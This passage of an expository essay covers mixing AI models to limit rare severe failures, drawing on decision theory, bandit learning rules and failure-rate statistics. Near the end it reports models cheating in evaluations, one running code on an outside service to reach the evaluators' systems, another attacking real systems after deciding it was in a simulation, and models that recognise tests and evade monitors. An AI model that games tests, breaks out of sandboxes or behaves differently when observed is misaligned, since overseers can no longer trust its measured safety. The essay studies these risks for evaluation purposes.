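A looks dangerous on the first scale because of its −100s, and B looks bad on the second because of its many −30s. The mixture is moderately bad on both, so a cautious operator strictly prefers it to either model. The calculation works like the one for two scenarios, except that the operator is uncertain about values instead of facts.

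Mixing loses its advantage if the operator averages the scales instead of going by the harsher one. With equal weights, a −30 counts as 50 points of harm and a −100 as 500, and all three options score −5. With any other weights, one of the models scores best. Mixing also can't help if the same model scores better on every scale. An operator who is confident that severe failures are disproportionately harmful would consider only scales like the first and commit to B.

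Mixing of this kind makes the models complementary, so losing one can reduce the use of another. Suppose a third model, C, loses 5.5 points on every task. While A and B are both available, the operator splits the tasks between them and ignores C. If B's developer withdraws it, the best choice is to send everything to C, and A's share falls from half to nothing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who strictly prefers some mixture must sometimes use an option less when another one disappears. An operator with a mixture shouldn't assume that the remaining models can take over the missing model's tasks.

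The cautious rule also explains the Allais choices. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution lowers only the gamble's value. When both options are gambles, the one offering $3,000 no longer has this advantage. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that, if the person considers finitely many utility functions, a strict desire to randomise goes together with this kind of bias towards certainty.

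### After the coin lands

Suppose the operator with two scales of harm tosses a coin and gets A. A is worth −7 and a new toss is worth −5, so by the same rule the operator should toss again. The same happens if the result is B. An operator who follows the rule at every moment will never use a model.

The manager with five projects has a similar problem. Delage and colleagues explain that once a dice roll has selected project 1 or project 4, the manager would rather have project 2, which scores better than either. If nobody can roll again, the manager has a reason to ignore the result and choose project 2.

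Critics use this inconsistency to construct a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave a person worse off. Suppose someone charges the operator a fee worth 1 point for each toss. Paying looks sensible because the toss improves the operator's position by 2 points. After the coin lands, paying for another toss looks just as sensible. After two tosses the operator has paid 2 points and still holds a model worth −7, for a total of −9, which is worse than using either model from the start.

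Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that people who follow two principles must maximise expected utility. The first is *dynamic consistency*, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. The second is *consequentialism*, which means judging each choice only by what can still happen. Anyone who strictly prefers randomising therefore has to give up one of them.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected consequentialism. He argued that a risk someone has already run still matters, even if nothing came of it. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son says his mother should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat. His mother can answer that he has already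 had his chance.

This reply stops the money pump, because the operator keeps the model that the first toss picked. But it also means that two operators with identical models and identical tasks ahead may have to act differently because one of them has already tossed a coin. This is easy to accept in the mother's case, because the son's lost chance was part of what made the toss fair. An operator who cares only about failures has no such reason to count a failure that B might have caused but didn't.

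*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the money pump doesn't prove irrationality in either kind of case. If people value features of a gamble for their own sake, as the mother values fairness, they may need repeated tosses to get what they want. If they value a gamble only for its possible results, nothing obliges them to apply the same ranking again at each step, and they can follow the plan that serves them best. This second point fits an operator well, because software can make the draw and send the task before anyone has time to reconsider.

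### Whether a coin toss removes ignorance

A parallel dispute concerns randomising when the probabilities are unknown. In Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of colours, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning. Raiffa used this in 1961 to criticise people who prefer to bet on the urn with a known mix, arguing that the coin toss leaves them no reason to favour it.

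Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, raises three objections to Raiffa's argument. In Ellsberg's puzzle the experimenter fixes the colour when asking people to choose between urns, so they can't choose it by tossing a coin. Someone who slightly prefers red may also refuse to bet on black after the coin lands tails. The most important objection is that Raiffa takes each colour of ball and averages over the coin, but it is just as natural to consider each side of the coin separately. After heads, the player holds a bet on red from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown, and after tails a bet on black from the same urn, so the uncertainty is still there.

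Saito combines the two views with a number δ between 0 and 1, which represents how far a person believes that the draw removes the uncertainty. The value of a random choice is

δ × (worst case of the mixture) + (1 − δ) × (average of the options' own worst cases).

In the example where one of two models has a flaw that causes a loss of 100 per task, each model's worst case is −100 and the mixture's is −50. A coin toss is therefore worth −100 + 50δ, compared with −100 for committing to one model. The benefit of randomising rises from zero at δ = 0 to the full 50 at δ = 1.

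In Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), whether a preference for randomising can be rational depends on the order of events. In their model, nature makes part of its choice before the person moves and the rest afterwards. Randomising protects against the first part but not the second.

| When the flaw arises | Commit to A or B | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | −100 | −50 |
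| After the draw, wherever it does most harm | −100 | −100 |

The first row covers a flaw already trained into a model, and the second covers an attacker who sees which model will answer and then picks a trick.

Standard theory makes this distinction hard to see. In *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) explain that the usual framework resolves the uncertain event first and the random device second. This order makes no difference under expected utility, but it rules out some plausible choices by people who dislike unknown odds, so Monet and Vergopoulos reverse it.

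Even in the first row, the problem of the landed coin returns, because A's worst case is −100 again once the draw has picked A. Saito cites a proof by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey that a dynamically consistent person has no preference for randomising under unknown odds. In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013), Hill disputes the general lesson people often draw from such results. He argues that dynamic consistency should concern the contingencies a person actually plans for, not ones a theorist selects, and that it is then compatible with both consequentialism and a dislike of unknown odds.

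### People who choose at random

Experiments can show whether people still prefer to randomise when they know what they are doing, though they can't settle whether that preference is rational. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. They paid each student for one of these choices, picked at random, so students couldn't build up a portfolio of winnings by varying their answers.

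In the first part, repeated questions were far apart and the students weren't told about the repetition. Of the students, 90% changed their answer at least once. Later, the students were told they would face the same question three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers. On one repetition of each question in the first part, the students could also pay a token worth five cents to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

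Nearly all the variation in students' answers came on questions where neither option was clearly better, such as an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56. When one option was clearly better, students almost always stuck to it. Of those who varied their answers when the same question was asked several times in a row, 79% said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In a separate test with stakes ten times as high, half the participants varied their answers. People who made Allais-type choices also tended to vary their answers more, as the cautious model predicts.

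These results are evidence against the idea that people randomise only by mistake. But a student who talks about diversifying when only one choice pays may be treating a lottery like a portfolio, a confusion that makes random mixing look safer than it is. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their data can't rule out that tastes shift from one question to the next, even within a row.

The link with unknown odds is weaker. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes an experiment in which more than 400 people chose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with an unknown mix. A win paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. When people made a single choice, 50% gave up the extra 20 cents for the known bag. Other participants made two choices, one for each colour, and a random draw determined which choice counted. The draw let them hedge as Raiffa described,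 and only about half as many chose the known bag both times.

The order of events had little effect. The share was 28.7% when the draw came before the choices and 25.3% when it came after a participant had drawn the chips. In a follow-up with 215 people, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the draw. According to Saito and to Ke and Zhang, this should have made the hedge useless. The share choosing the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower than without a draw, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.093).

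People may therefore use a hedge that the experiment gives them, yet not want to create one themselves. *Randomize at your own Risk* cites an earlier experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler in which only 6 of 35 people who disliked unknown odds also liked randomising. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang found that many people didn't fully understand the problem they faced. Clearer explanations moved their choices closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict, which suggests that confusion doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

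### A new draw for every task

The objection to lotteries is strongest when a single draw determines which model is used throughout. If an operator tosses a coin once and then signs a year's contract for the chosen model, the pooled results will be either A's or B's. Under the cautious rule with two scales of harm, each set of results is worth −7.

If the operator instead tosses a coin for each task, then over 10,000 tasks there is about a 95% chance that A will handle between 49% and 51% of them. The pooled results will then almost certainly be close to the mixture's, a record that neither model produces by itself. The mixture is therefore a third prize that the operator actually receives, rather than a chance of winning one of the other two.

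Tossing separately for each task also removes most of the temptation to toss again. Each toss settles only one ten-thousandth of the pool, and the operator has no reason to expect that redoing it would improve the shares. After 5,000 tasks, the best plan for the rest is still an equal split, so the operator can follow the original plan without ignoring the future or giving weight to past risks. Alternating between the models has the same effect without any tosses.

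When a model is drawn separately for each of many tasks, it also matters less whether a flaw arises before or after the draw. If there are two equally likely models and one stays flawed throughout, that model will get about half the tasks whether the flaw arose before the first draw or just after it. The order still matters if someone, such as an attacker, can respond to each draw separately.

Repeating a task doesn't give an operator a reason to mix models if they had none for a single task. An operator who uses expected utility or lower-tail CVaR still does at least as well with one model as with a mix, however many tasks there are. An operator with only one critical task can't rely on each model handling a share of the tasks.

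## Whether the weights can be learned before a catastrophe

An operator with many tasks and a good reason to mix models still has to find the right weights. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the operator knows how often each model fails. In practice the operator has to learn this from results, and the most important failures are the ones that occur least often.

With a limit on severe failures, the weights depend on a few averages, such as each model's failure rate. A criterion such as the Gini deviation makes them depend on each model's whole distribution of outcomes. Bandit researchers have designed learning rules for this harder case.

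### How a learning rule finds a mixture

The rules that Tatlı and colleagues propose have three parts.

1. *Estimate each model's whole distribution.* The rule records what fraction of a model's results lies at or below each score.
2. *Search a grid of weights.* With two models and steps of 10%, there are 11 candidate mixtures. The rule can calculate every candidate's score from the models' separate records, without trying the mixture out.
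3. *Give the next task to the model furthest below its target share.* Suppose the target is 80% and 20%, and the first 100 tasks went 75 to one model and 25 to the other. The first model is five tasks short, so it gets the next one.

The third step involves no lottery, but it needs a stable target. If the rule switched between two equally good sets of weights, it would end up with a blend that could be worse than both, so it keeps its previous weights as long as they are still among the best.

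The grid grows quickly with the number of models. Five models and steps of 1% give about 4.6 million candidates. Tatlı and colleagues also offer a version that starts with a coarse grid and zooms in on the best part, but their proof that it works covers only tasks that either succeed or fail. They suspect that it may not work for some other distributions.

### Exploring first or learning throughout

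The simplest rule is explore-then-commit. It gives every model the same number of tasks, picks the best weights on the grid, and uses the remaining tasks to bring the shares into line. The guarantee requires an exploration phase of

N = 256·K·e·(2KL/δ)^(2/q) × [32/√e + √log(2KT²(ε^(−(K−1)) + 1))]²

tasks, where K is the number of models, T the total number of tasks and ε the grid step. L and q describe how strongly the criterion reacts to errors in the estimated distributions. The troublesome quantity is δ, the gap in score between the best and second-best weights on the grid. The operator has to know δ in advance, but can't calculate it without knowing the distributions that the exploration is supposed to reveal.

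The gap between the best and next-best scores can also be tiny. In the earlier Gini example, one model succeeds in 40% of tasks and the other in 90%, and the best weights are 80% and 20%. On a grid with steps of 10%, the best score is 0.25 and the next best is 0.2475. With L = 1 and q = 1, the formula gives more than two trillion exploratory tasks.

Much of that effort goes into distinguishing weights that are almost equally good. If the models succeed in 30% and 70% of tasks and the grid allows only thirds, weights of one third and two thirds tie exactly. The gap between them is zero, so the exploration would never end, even though either choice would do. Tatlı and colleagues suggest using the gap to the third-best weights in such cases.

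Their second rule doesn't need the gap. It surrounds each model's record with a confidence set, which contains every distribution close enough to the record to be plausible. It then picks the weights with the highest score that any plausible distributions would allow. Like the bonus in U-UCB, the rule for finding the best single model, this favours models with short records. After n tasks, the radius of the set is

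16(√(2e log T) + 32)/√n,

measured by the Wasserstein distance, without the squaring used earlier. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no two distributions are more than 1 apart. With a million tasks in total, a model's confidence set therefore rules nothing out until that model has handled about 423,000 of them. Constants in proofs like this are usually far larger than necessary, but an operator who shrinks them gives up the guarantee.

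### How quickly the regret falls

Regret is the score of the best mixture minus the score of the shares the rule used. Part of it arises because the grid may not contain the exact best weights, and the rest because the rule misses its target shares. On a fixed grid, this second part shrinks in proportion to (log T/T)^q for explore-then-commit. It shrinks more slowly for the confidence-bound rule, in proportion to the square root of that quantity, because that rule is not given the gap.

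The exponent q is 1 for the Gini deviation, so the score changes at most in proportion to an error in the distribution. For the criterion h(u) = √u, q is ½, and an error of 0.01 can change the score by about 0.1.

A finer grid reduces the first part of the regret but makes neighbouring weights harder to tell apart. When the best mixture lies at a smooth peak, halving the grid step cuts the gap to about a quarter, because the curve is nearly flat there. Balancing the two parts of the regret gives much slower overall rates. The table shows these rates for the Gini deviation when the best mixture is at such a peak, ignoring logarithmic factors.

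| Learning rule | Bound in the conference paper | Bound in the later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/5) |
| Confidence bounds | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/6) |

The conference paper by Tatlı and colleagues gets better exponents by using the fact that, near a smooth peak, a small error in the weights lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many tasks with an exponent of 1/3 and a million times as many with 1/6. At its faster rate, U-UCB needs only slightly more than ten times as many.

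These are upper bounds, so the rules may do better in practice. The conference paper's main simulation used the 40% and 90% models and 1,000 trials. In it, the confidence-bound rule had lower regret than both explore-then-commit and uniform sampling, which gives every model the same share. Explore-then-commit did worse because half of its exploration went to the 90% model, which should get only a fifth of the tasks.

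Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though. Its Gini deviation is 0.2275 in this example, while always using the 40% model gives 0.24, so a rule could beat the baseline without mixing models. The later paper more usefully compares the confidence-bound rule with single models. With three models and 100 trials, the rule eventually scored higher than any of them on both the Gini deviation and Wang's right-tail deviation.

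The simulated explore-then-commit rule also differed slightly from the one in the theorem. The required exploration phase was sometimes too long to simulate, so Tatlı and colleagues replaced it with one that depended on the grid step. The simulations used either pass-or-fail tasks or scores with a bell-shaped distribution, so they didn't test how well the rules work when failures are rare and severe.

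### Giving a dangerous model a permanent share

An ordinary bandit rule gives an inferior model a number of tasks that grows only with the logarithm of the total number of tasks, so the model's share falls towards zero. A mixture rule can't do this because, as Tatlı and colleagues explain, every model with a positive weight must receive a number of tasks proportional to the total.

Suppose a model fails severely in 1% of tasks. Out of T tasks, an ordinary rule might assign it 100 × log T, while a mixture assigns it 20%.

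| Total tasks | Severe failures under the ordinary rule | Severe failures in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 2,000 |

The 2,000 failures would happen even if the operator had known the best weights from the start, so they aren't caused by having to learn the weights. An operator who sets a limit on failures has at least decided that this many are acceptable. But if the criterion rewards spread, the failures may be the reason the model has a share.

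Learning the weights can itself cause severe failures. In the simulation with two models, the confidence-bound rule gave each model a tenth of all tasks before it began choosing between them. Over a million tasks, the dangerous model would get 100,000 tasks in this phase and cause about 1,000 severe failures, regardless of the early results. The regret formula has no separate term for these failures. It compares only the final shares with the best ones, so a rule that eventually gave the dangerous model the right share could have zero regret.

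### Learning without an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus, which makes the rule optimistic about models with short records, uses up tasks and may be unnecessary for some criteria. Dibaei Nia and Farnia tested a rule called Mixture-Greedy on image generators. It first draws some images from every generator. Then it repeatedly calculates the weights that score best on the images so far and uses them to pick the next generator at random. Across several datasets and measures of quality and diversity, adding an exploration bonus consistently slowed learning.

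They explain that a criterion that rewards diversity makes separate exploration unnecessary. Dropping a generator makes the collection less varied and lowers the score, so the greedy weights keep every generator in use and data on each one keeps accumulating. They prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. For a diversity measure called the Vendi score, the proof requires enough initial images from each generator, and each must produce something that the others almost never do.

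None of this helps an operator who uses lower-tail CVaR, because the best choice is then a single model and the criterion includes no reason to keep using the others. Take models A and B from the running example, which score −20 and −30 on their worst 5% of tasks. Suppose a greedy rule starts by giving each model 50 tasks. There is a 39% chance that A fails at least once. A single failure lowers A's estimated CVaR to −40, while B's estimate can never fall below −30. The rule then drops A, the better model, and never gives it the tasks that would correct the estimate.

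### Shares that depend on luck

Even a good learning rule can divide tasks very differently from one run to the next. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, simulated Thompson sampling, a popular rule that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. Both options succeeded half the time. Across 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each, the first option received anywhere from almost none to almost all of the rounds.

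They prove that this is more than a quirk of one rule. Let S be the standard deviation of the number of tasks an option receives, and R the total regret, both in the worst case. For any rule that learns,

R × S is at least of order T^(3/2).

The lowest possible R is of order √T, and achieving it forces S up to its maximum order, T. Over 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants, a regret of 100 comes with a standard deviation of 10,000, and reducing the standard deviation to 1,000 raises the regret to 1,000. Only a rule that ignores results, such as strict alternation, can keep the shares perfectly stable.

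The theorem concerns ordinary bandits, where the aim is the highest mean, and the instability is worst when the means are nearly equal. That could be dangerous if the tails differ. Suppose one model always scores −1, while another scores −100 in 1% of tasks and 0 in the rest, which also averages −1. The averages give no basis for choosing between them, so a rule that uses only averages might give the second model 10% of 10,000 tasks in one run and 90% in another, resulting in about 10 severe failures in the first run and about 90 in the second.

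For an operator who uses CVaR, mixing two models with the same CVaR can also lower the score. A learner that keeps switching between them because it can't distinguish them may therefore do worse than one that picks either model arbitrarily and stays with it.

### Losses with heavy tails

The guarantees from Tatlı and colleagues assume that scores are *sub-Gaussian*, which means extreme results become rarer at least as fast as under a bell curve. The Pareto losses discussed earlier violate this assumption.

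If losses are capped, the theorem technically applies again, because any bounded score is sub-Gaussian after rescaling. But if scores run from −1,000,000 to 0, the operator may have to divide them all by 500,000 to meet the theorem's conditions. This shrinks the gap δ by the same factor, and for a criterion with q = 1, the exploration phase grows with the square of that factor.

Other researchers have designed rules specifically for heavy tails. These rules require the average of the p-th power of the score's size to be finite for some number p between 1 and 2, and the difficulty depends on p. The regret bound in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020) contains a term proportional to (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)), where Δ is the difference in mean between the best model and another. Halving Δ doubles this term if p is 2, quadruples it if p is 1.5, and multiplies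 it by 1,024 if p is 1.1. Some methods also require the operator to know something about the tails beforehand. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) presents algorithms meant to avoid this requirement.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards*, go further by covering a class of risk measures. Their rule, DistLCB, builds confidence intervals from the Wasserstein distance and works for any risk measure that changes at most in proportion to that distance. For bandits with risk measures, they also derive the first lower bounds on regret that depend on the gaps between options, and prove that DistLCB matches these bounds in the long run. An extension handles several risk measures at once.

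An operator with heavy-tailed losses can therefore use a rule with guarantees. But because these guarantees match a lower bound, no rule can do much better, and the bound itself may be high. The Wasserstein distance is also finite only if the mean is, so the guarantees don't cover losses with an infinite mean.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

For rare failures, the number of tests needed is a bigger obstacle than the choice of learning rule. If a model's true rate of severe failure is p, its chance of completing n independent tests without one is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes all n tests has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate.

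Estimating the failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures.

| Failure rate | Failure-free tests needed to show that the rate is no higher | Tests needed to estimate it to within 10% | Expected failures in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
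| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The last column is the same in every row. When failures are rarer, learning the rate takes longer but involves just as many failures. If a single failure would be ruinous, an operator who learns only from real tasks will be ruined long before learning the rate.

Comparing two models is a little easier. If one model fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks and another on 2 in 10,000, an operator needs about 235,000 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those tests would produce about 70 failures in total.

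Smaller tests usually find no failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a smaller trial. If two models both pass, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is 0.3%, and the operator has no basis for giving one a larger share than the other. If the operator instead requires 30,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, even a model twice as safe as required, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing.

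Operators can move most of the failures into a test environment, where they should do no harm. That doesn't always work, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed. AISI describes another cybersecurity test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to get at AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

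### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Measuring how close a model comes to failing can reduce the number of tests needed. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a prompt that produces a harmless answer in one test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the model's internal probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear.

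As the number of prompts grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them. The forecast takes three steps.

1. *Convert each elicitation probability p to a score*, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. *Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.* Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line.
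3. *Extend the line* to the number of prompts expected in use.

The forecast assumes, in effect, that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

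| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, rather than only the highest-risk ones, underestimated it in 72%.

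A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that hasn't happened yet, but it is too coarse for setting weights. In the earlier example with a 1% limit on failures, the stronger model failed in 2% of tasks and received 47% of them. If its true failure rate were 20%, the same mixture would fail in about 9.5% of tasks. If it were 0.2%, the operator could use the stronger model for everything and stay under the limit. Forecasts this rough are more useful for choosing between models whose failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

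The method also requires someone to specify the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a harmful answer because they had already written that answer down, which nobody can do for a failure they haven't imagined. The calculation is harder for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

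### Models that suspect a test

That last assumption can fail even when the prompts match, if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, a model never fails when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If such a model suspects 96% of tests, its measured failure rate is a twenty-fifth of the real one. Passing 1,000 tests would normally put the failure rate below 0.3%, but if only 40 of those tests were free of suspicion, the bound is about 7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 75,000 tests. An operator can't simply discard the tests the model suspected, because the remaining 4% may be unusual tasks.

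The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. A model can consider a possibility and reject it, or behave the same way regardless. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the break-ins described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that it was in a simulation. The measured tail could therefore be better or worse than the true one, and the operator doesn't know which.

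Failures can also go unnoticed. AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, n tests with no detected failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.75/n instead of 3/n. This correction is small compared with the one for suspicion, but it may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026), who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recounts giving the Senate a similar warning about the tools for detecting misaligned AI.

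If models do behave better when they suspect a test, learned weights will favour the models that are best at recognising tests. Suppose two models each fail in 2% of real tasks but never when they suspect a test. One suspects 96% of tests and the other 50%, so their measured failure rates are 0.08% and 1%. If the second model were more valuable, an operator with a limit of 0.5% would give it 46% of the tasks and leave the rest to the first, which looks safer. The mixture would meet the limit in testing but fail in 2% of real tasks, four times the limit.

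## Whether the weights survive changes in the models and tasks

The best weights for one set of models and tasks may not remain the best. Developers update the models, users bring new kinds of work, and the operator may change its mind about which failures matter. Each change may move the best weights a long way or hardly at all, but the size of the move is often a poor guide to how much the operator loses by keeping the old weights.

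### One change for each example

The table changes one number in each of four earlier examples.

| Reason for the weights | Change | Best share for the model that changed | Result with the old share | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini deviation, higher preferred | The 40% model now succeeds in 45% of tasks | 80% → 89% | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| Limit of 1% on severe failures | The stronger model fails in 4% of tasks instead of 2% | 47% → 23% | 1.95% of tasks fail | 1% of tasks fail |
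| Hidden flaw in one of two models | A's flaw would cost 200 per task instead of 100 | 50% → 33% | worst case of 100 | worst case of 67 |
| Lower-tail CVaR at 5% | Model A fails in 2% of tasks instead of 1% | 100% → 0% | −40 | −30 |

With the Gini deviation, the operator can ignore the change. The score is ¼ − (m − ½)², where m is the overall success rate. The old weights now give an m of 54%, so they score 0.04², or 0.0016, below the maximum of ¼, a loss of less than 1%. If the weaker model improves further, to a 55% success rate, the operator should use it alone, but the old weights still score only about 5% less.

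The best weights can also change a lot when a model's success rate changes slightly, even if keeping the old weights would make little difference. If two models succeed in 49% and 51% of tasks, the best mixture is equal. If the first model's rate rises to 49.5%, its best share rises from half to two thirds, but an operator who keeps equal weights loses only about 0.000006.

The old weights do well here because the Gini curve has a rounded top, so small errors in the weights lower the score only slightly. The mean-median deviation has a pointed top, so small errors lower the score more. After the same change from 40% to 45%, the old weights score 0.46 on this measure out of a possible 0.50, a loss of 8%. For tasks that succeed or fail, Tatlı and colleagues bound the loss on the mean-median deviation by the error in the mixture, while their bound for the Gini deviation uses the square of that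 error.

The best mixture is much more sensitive to changes when there is a limit on failures. It fails exactly as often as the limit allows, so any increase in the stronger model's failure rate puts it over the limit. If that rate halves to 1%, the operator could send every task to the stronger model, and keeping the old share loses 2.1 points of value per task. An operator can guard against an increase by planning for a 4% failure rate from the start. If the true rate stays at 2%, this loses about one point per task.

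In the example with a hidden flaw, the best weights make the two scenarios equally bad. If either model's possible loss then grows and the weights stay the same, the worst case grows in proportion. If A's possible loss doubles, the equal mixture has a worst case of 100, the same as using B alone, so mixing has no advantage until the operator adjusts the weights.

With CVaR, the best choice switches from using A for every task to using B for every task when A's failure rate passes 1.5%. This is because A's score falls by 20 points for each percentage point of failures, while B's stays at −30. The loss from staying with A is only 2 points at a failure rate of 1.6%, but it reaches 30 points at 3%.

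Moving the tasks to the better model gradually is no improvement on switching all at once, because any mixture along the way scores worse than the better model. A gradual move can still limit the damage if something goes unexpectedly wrong.

The weights are most stable when a batch of tasks is split between models to limit the total loss. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and one model's chance then doubles. An equal split still gives the lowest average loss over the worst 1% of totals, and this average rises only from 5,050 to 5,100. Giving the riskier model fewer tasks wouldn't lower it, because the other model would then have more tasks to fail. The greater danger is that the two models come to share more of their flaws, which raises the average whatever the weights.

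### Judging each month or the whole record

Suppose model A fails in 1% of tasks in January and 2% in February, so its value falls from −20 to −40. Model B stays at −30, which is worse than A in January but better in February. An operator who handles the same number of tasks each month might therefore switch from A to B on 1 February.

| Plan | CVaR in January | CVaR in February | CVaR of both months together |
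|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | −20 | −40 | −30 |
| B throughout | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| A, then B | −20 | −30 | −37 |

The operator who uses the better model each month has the worst record overall. Half of the two-month record comes from A and half from B, so it has the same weakness as a random mixture. Benac and Godin (2021), in *Risk Averse Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that choosing the option with the best CVaR at each step may not give the best CVaR over the whole run.

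An operator who is accountable for each month separately should switch, while one who cares about the two months as a whole has a reason to stay with A. That reason is awkward because A is now the worse model and the case for keeping it depends on tasks already finished. The problem doesn't arise if the operator averages the harm of each failure, because the best choice in February then doesn't depend on what happened in January.

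### When only the tasks change

Weights can fail even if the models don't change. In the earlier example of routing by request, half the tasks were delicate, the stronger model failed much more often on those, and the limit was 1%. The table shows what happens if the delicate share rises to 70%.

| Rule | Failures with 50% delicate tasks | Failures with 70% delicate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Send 47% of all tasks to the stronger model | 1.00% | 1.28% |
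| Send it all routine tasks and 41% of delicate ones | 1.00% | 1.20% |
| Send it all routine tasks and 26% of delicate ones | 0.75% | 0.85% |

Only the last rule stays within the limit. It keeps each kind of task at or below 1% separately, so no change in their proportions can push the total above 1%. When half of the tasks are delicate, it yields 0.3 points less value per task than the second rule. It still fails if the delicate tasks themselves become more dangerous.

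An operator's priorities can change too. One who starts to worry about the worst 1% of tasks instead of the worst 5% should switch from A to B, although neither model has changed. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) studies learning rules for this situation. Its bound on regret depends on the sum of a measure of changes in the risk level and a measure of changes in the losses, so changing priorities make learning harder in much the same way as changing losses do.

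### How quickly models change

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes around 100,000 tasks. If a new version of an operator's model came out every 12 days, the operator would need to run more than 8,000 tasks a day on one model to finish before the next release. Operators have more time if they can keep using the old version after a new one comes out.

A new version of a model may also behave very differently from the old one. For example, the old version might fail on 40% of tasks of a difficult type, and the new version on 3%.

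The operator values this model more than a second one that fails in 1% of these tasks, and tolerates a failure rate of 5%. The operator could give about a tenth of the tasks to the old version of this model, but all of them to the new version. A change this large makes the old weights useless as a guide to the new ones.

An update can also make a model worse. Suppose an operator has a 1% limit on failures and fears that an untested version could fail in 40% of tasks. If the alternative fails in 0.1%, the operator should give the untested version no more than 2.3% of the tasks.

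Providers mark some model changes with a new version number. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) cites earlier research showing that providers also update models without notice, in ways that shift their quality. An operator can discover these unannounced changes only from results.

### Bandits that change over time

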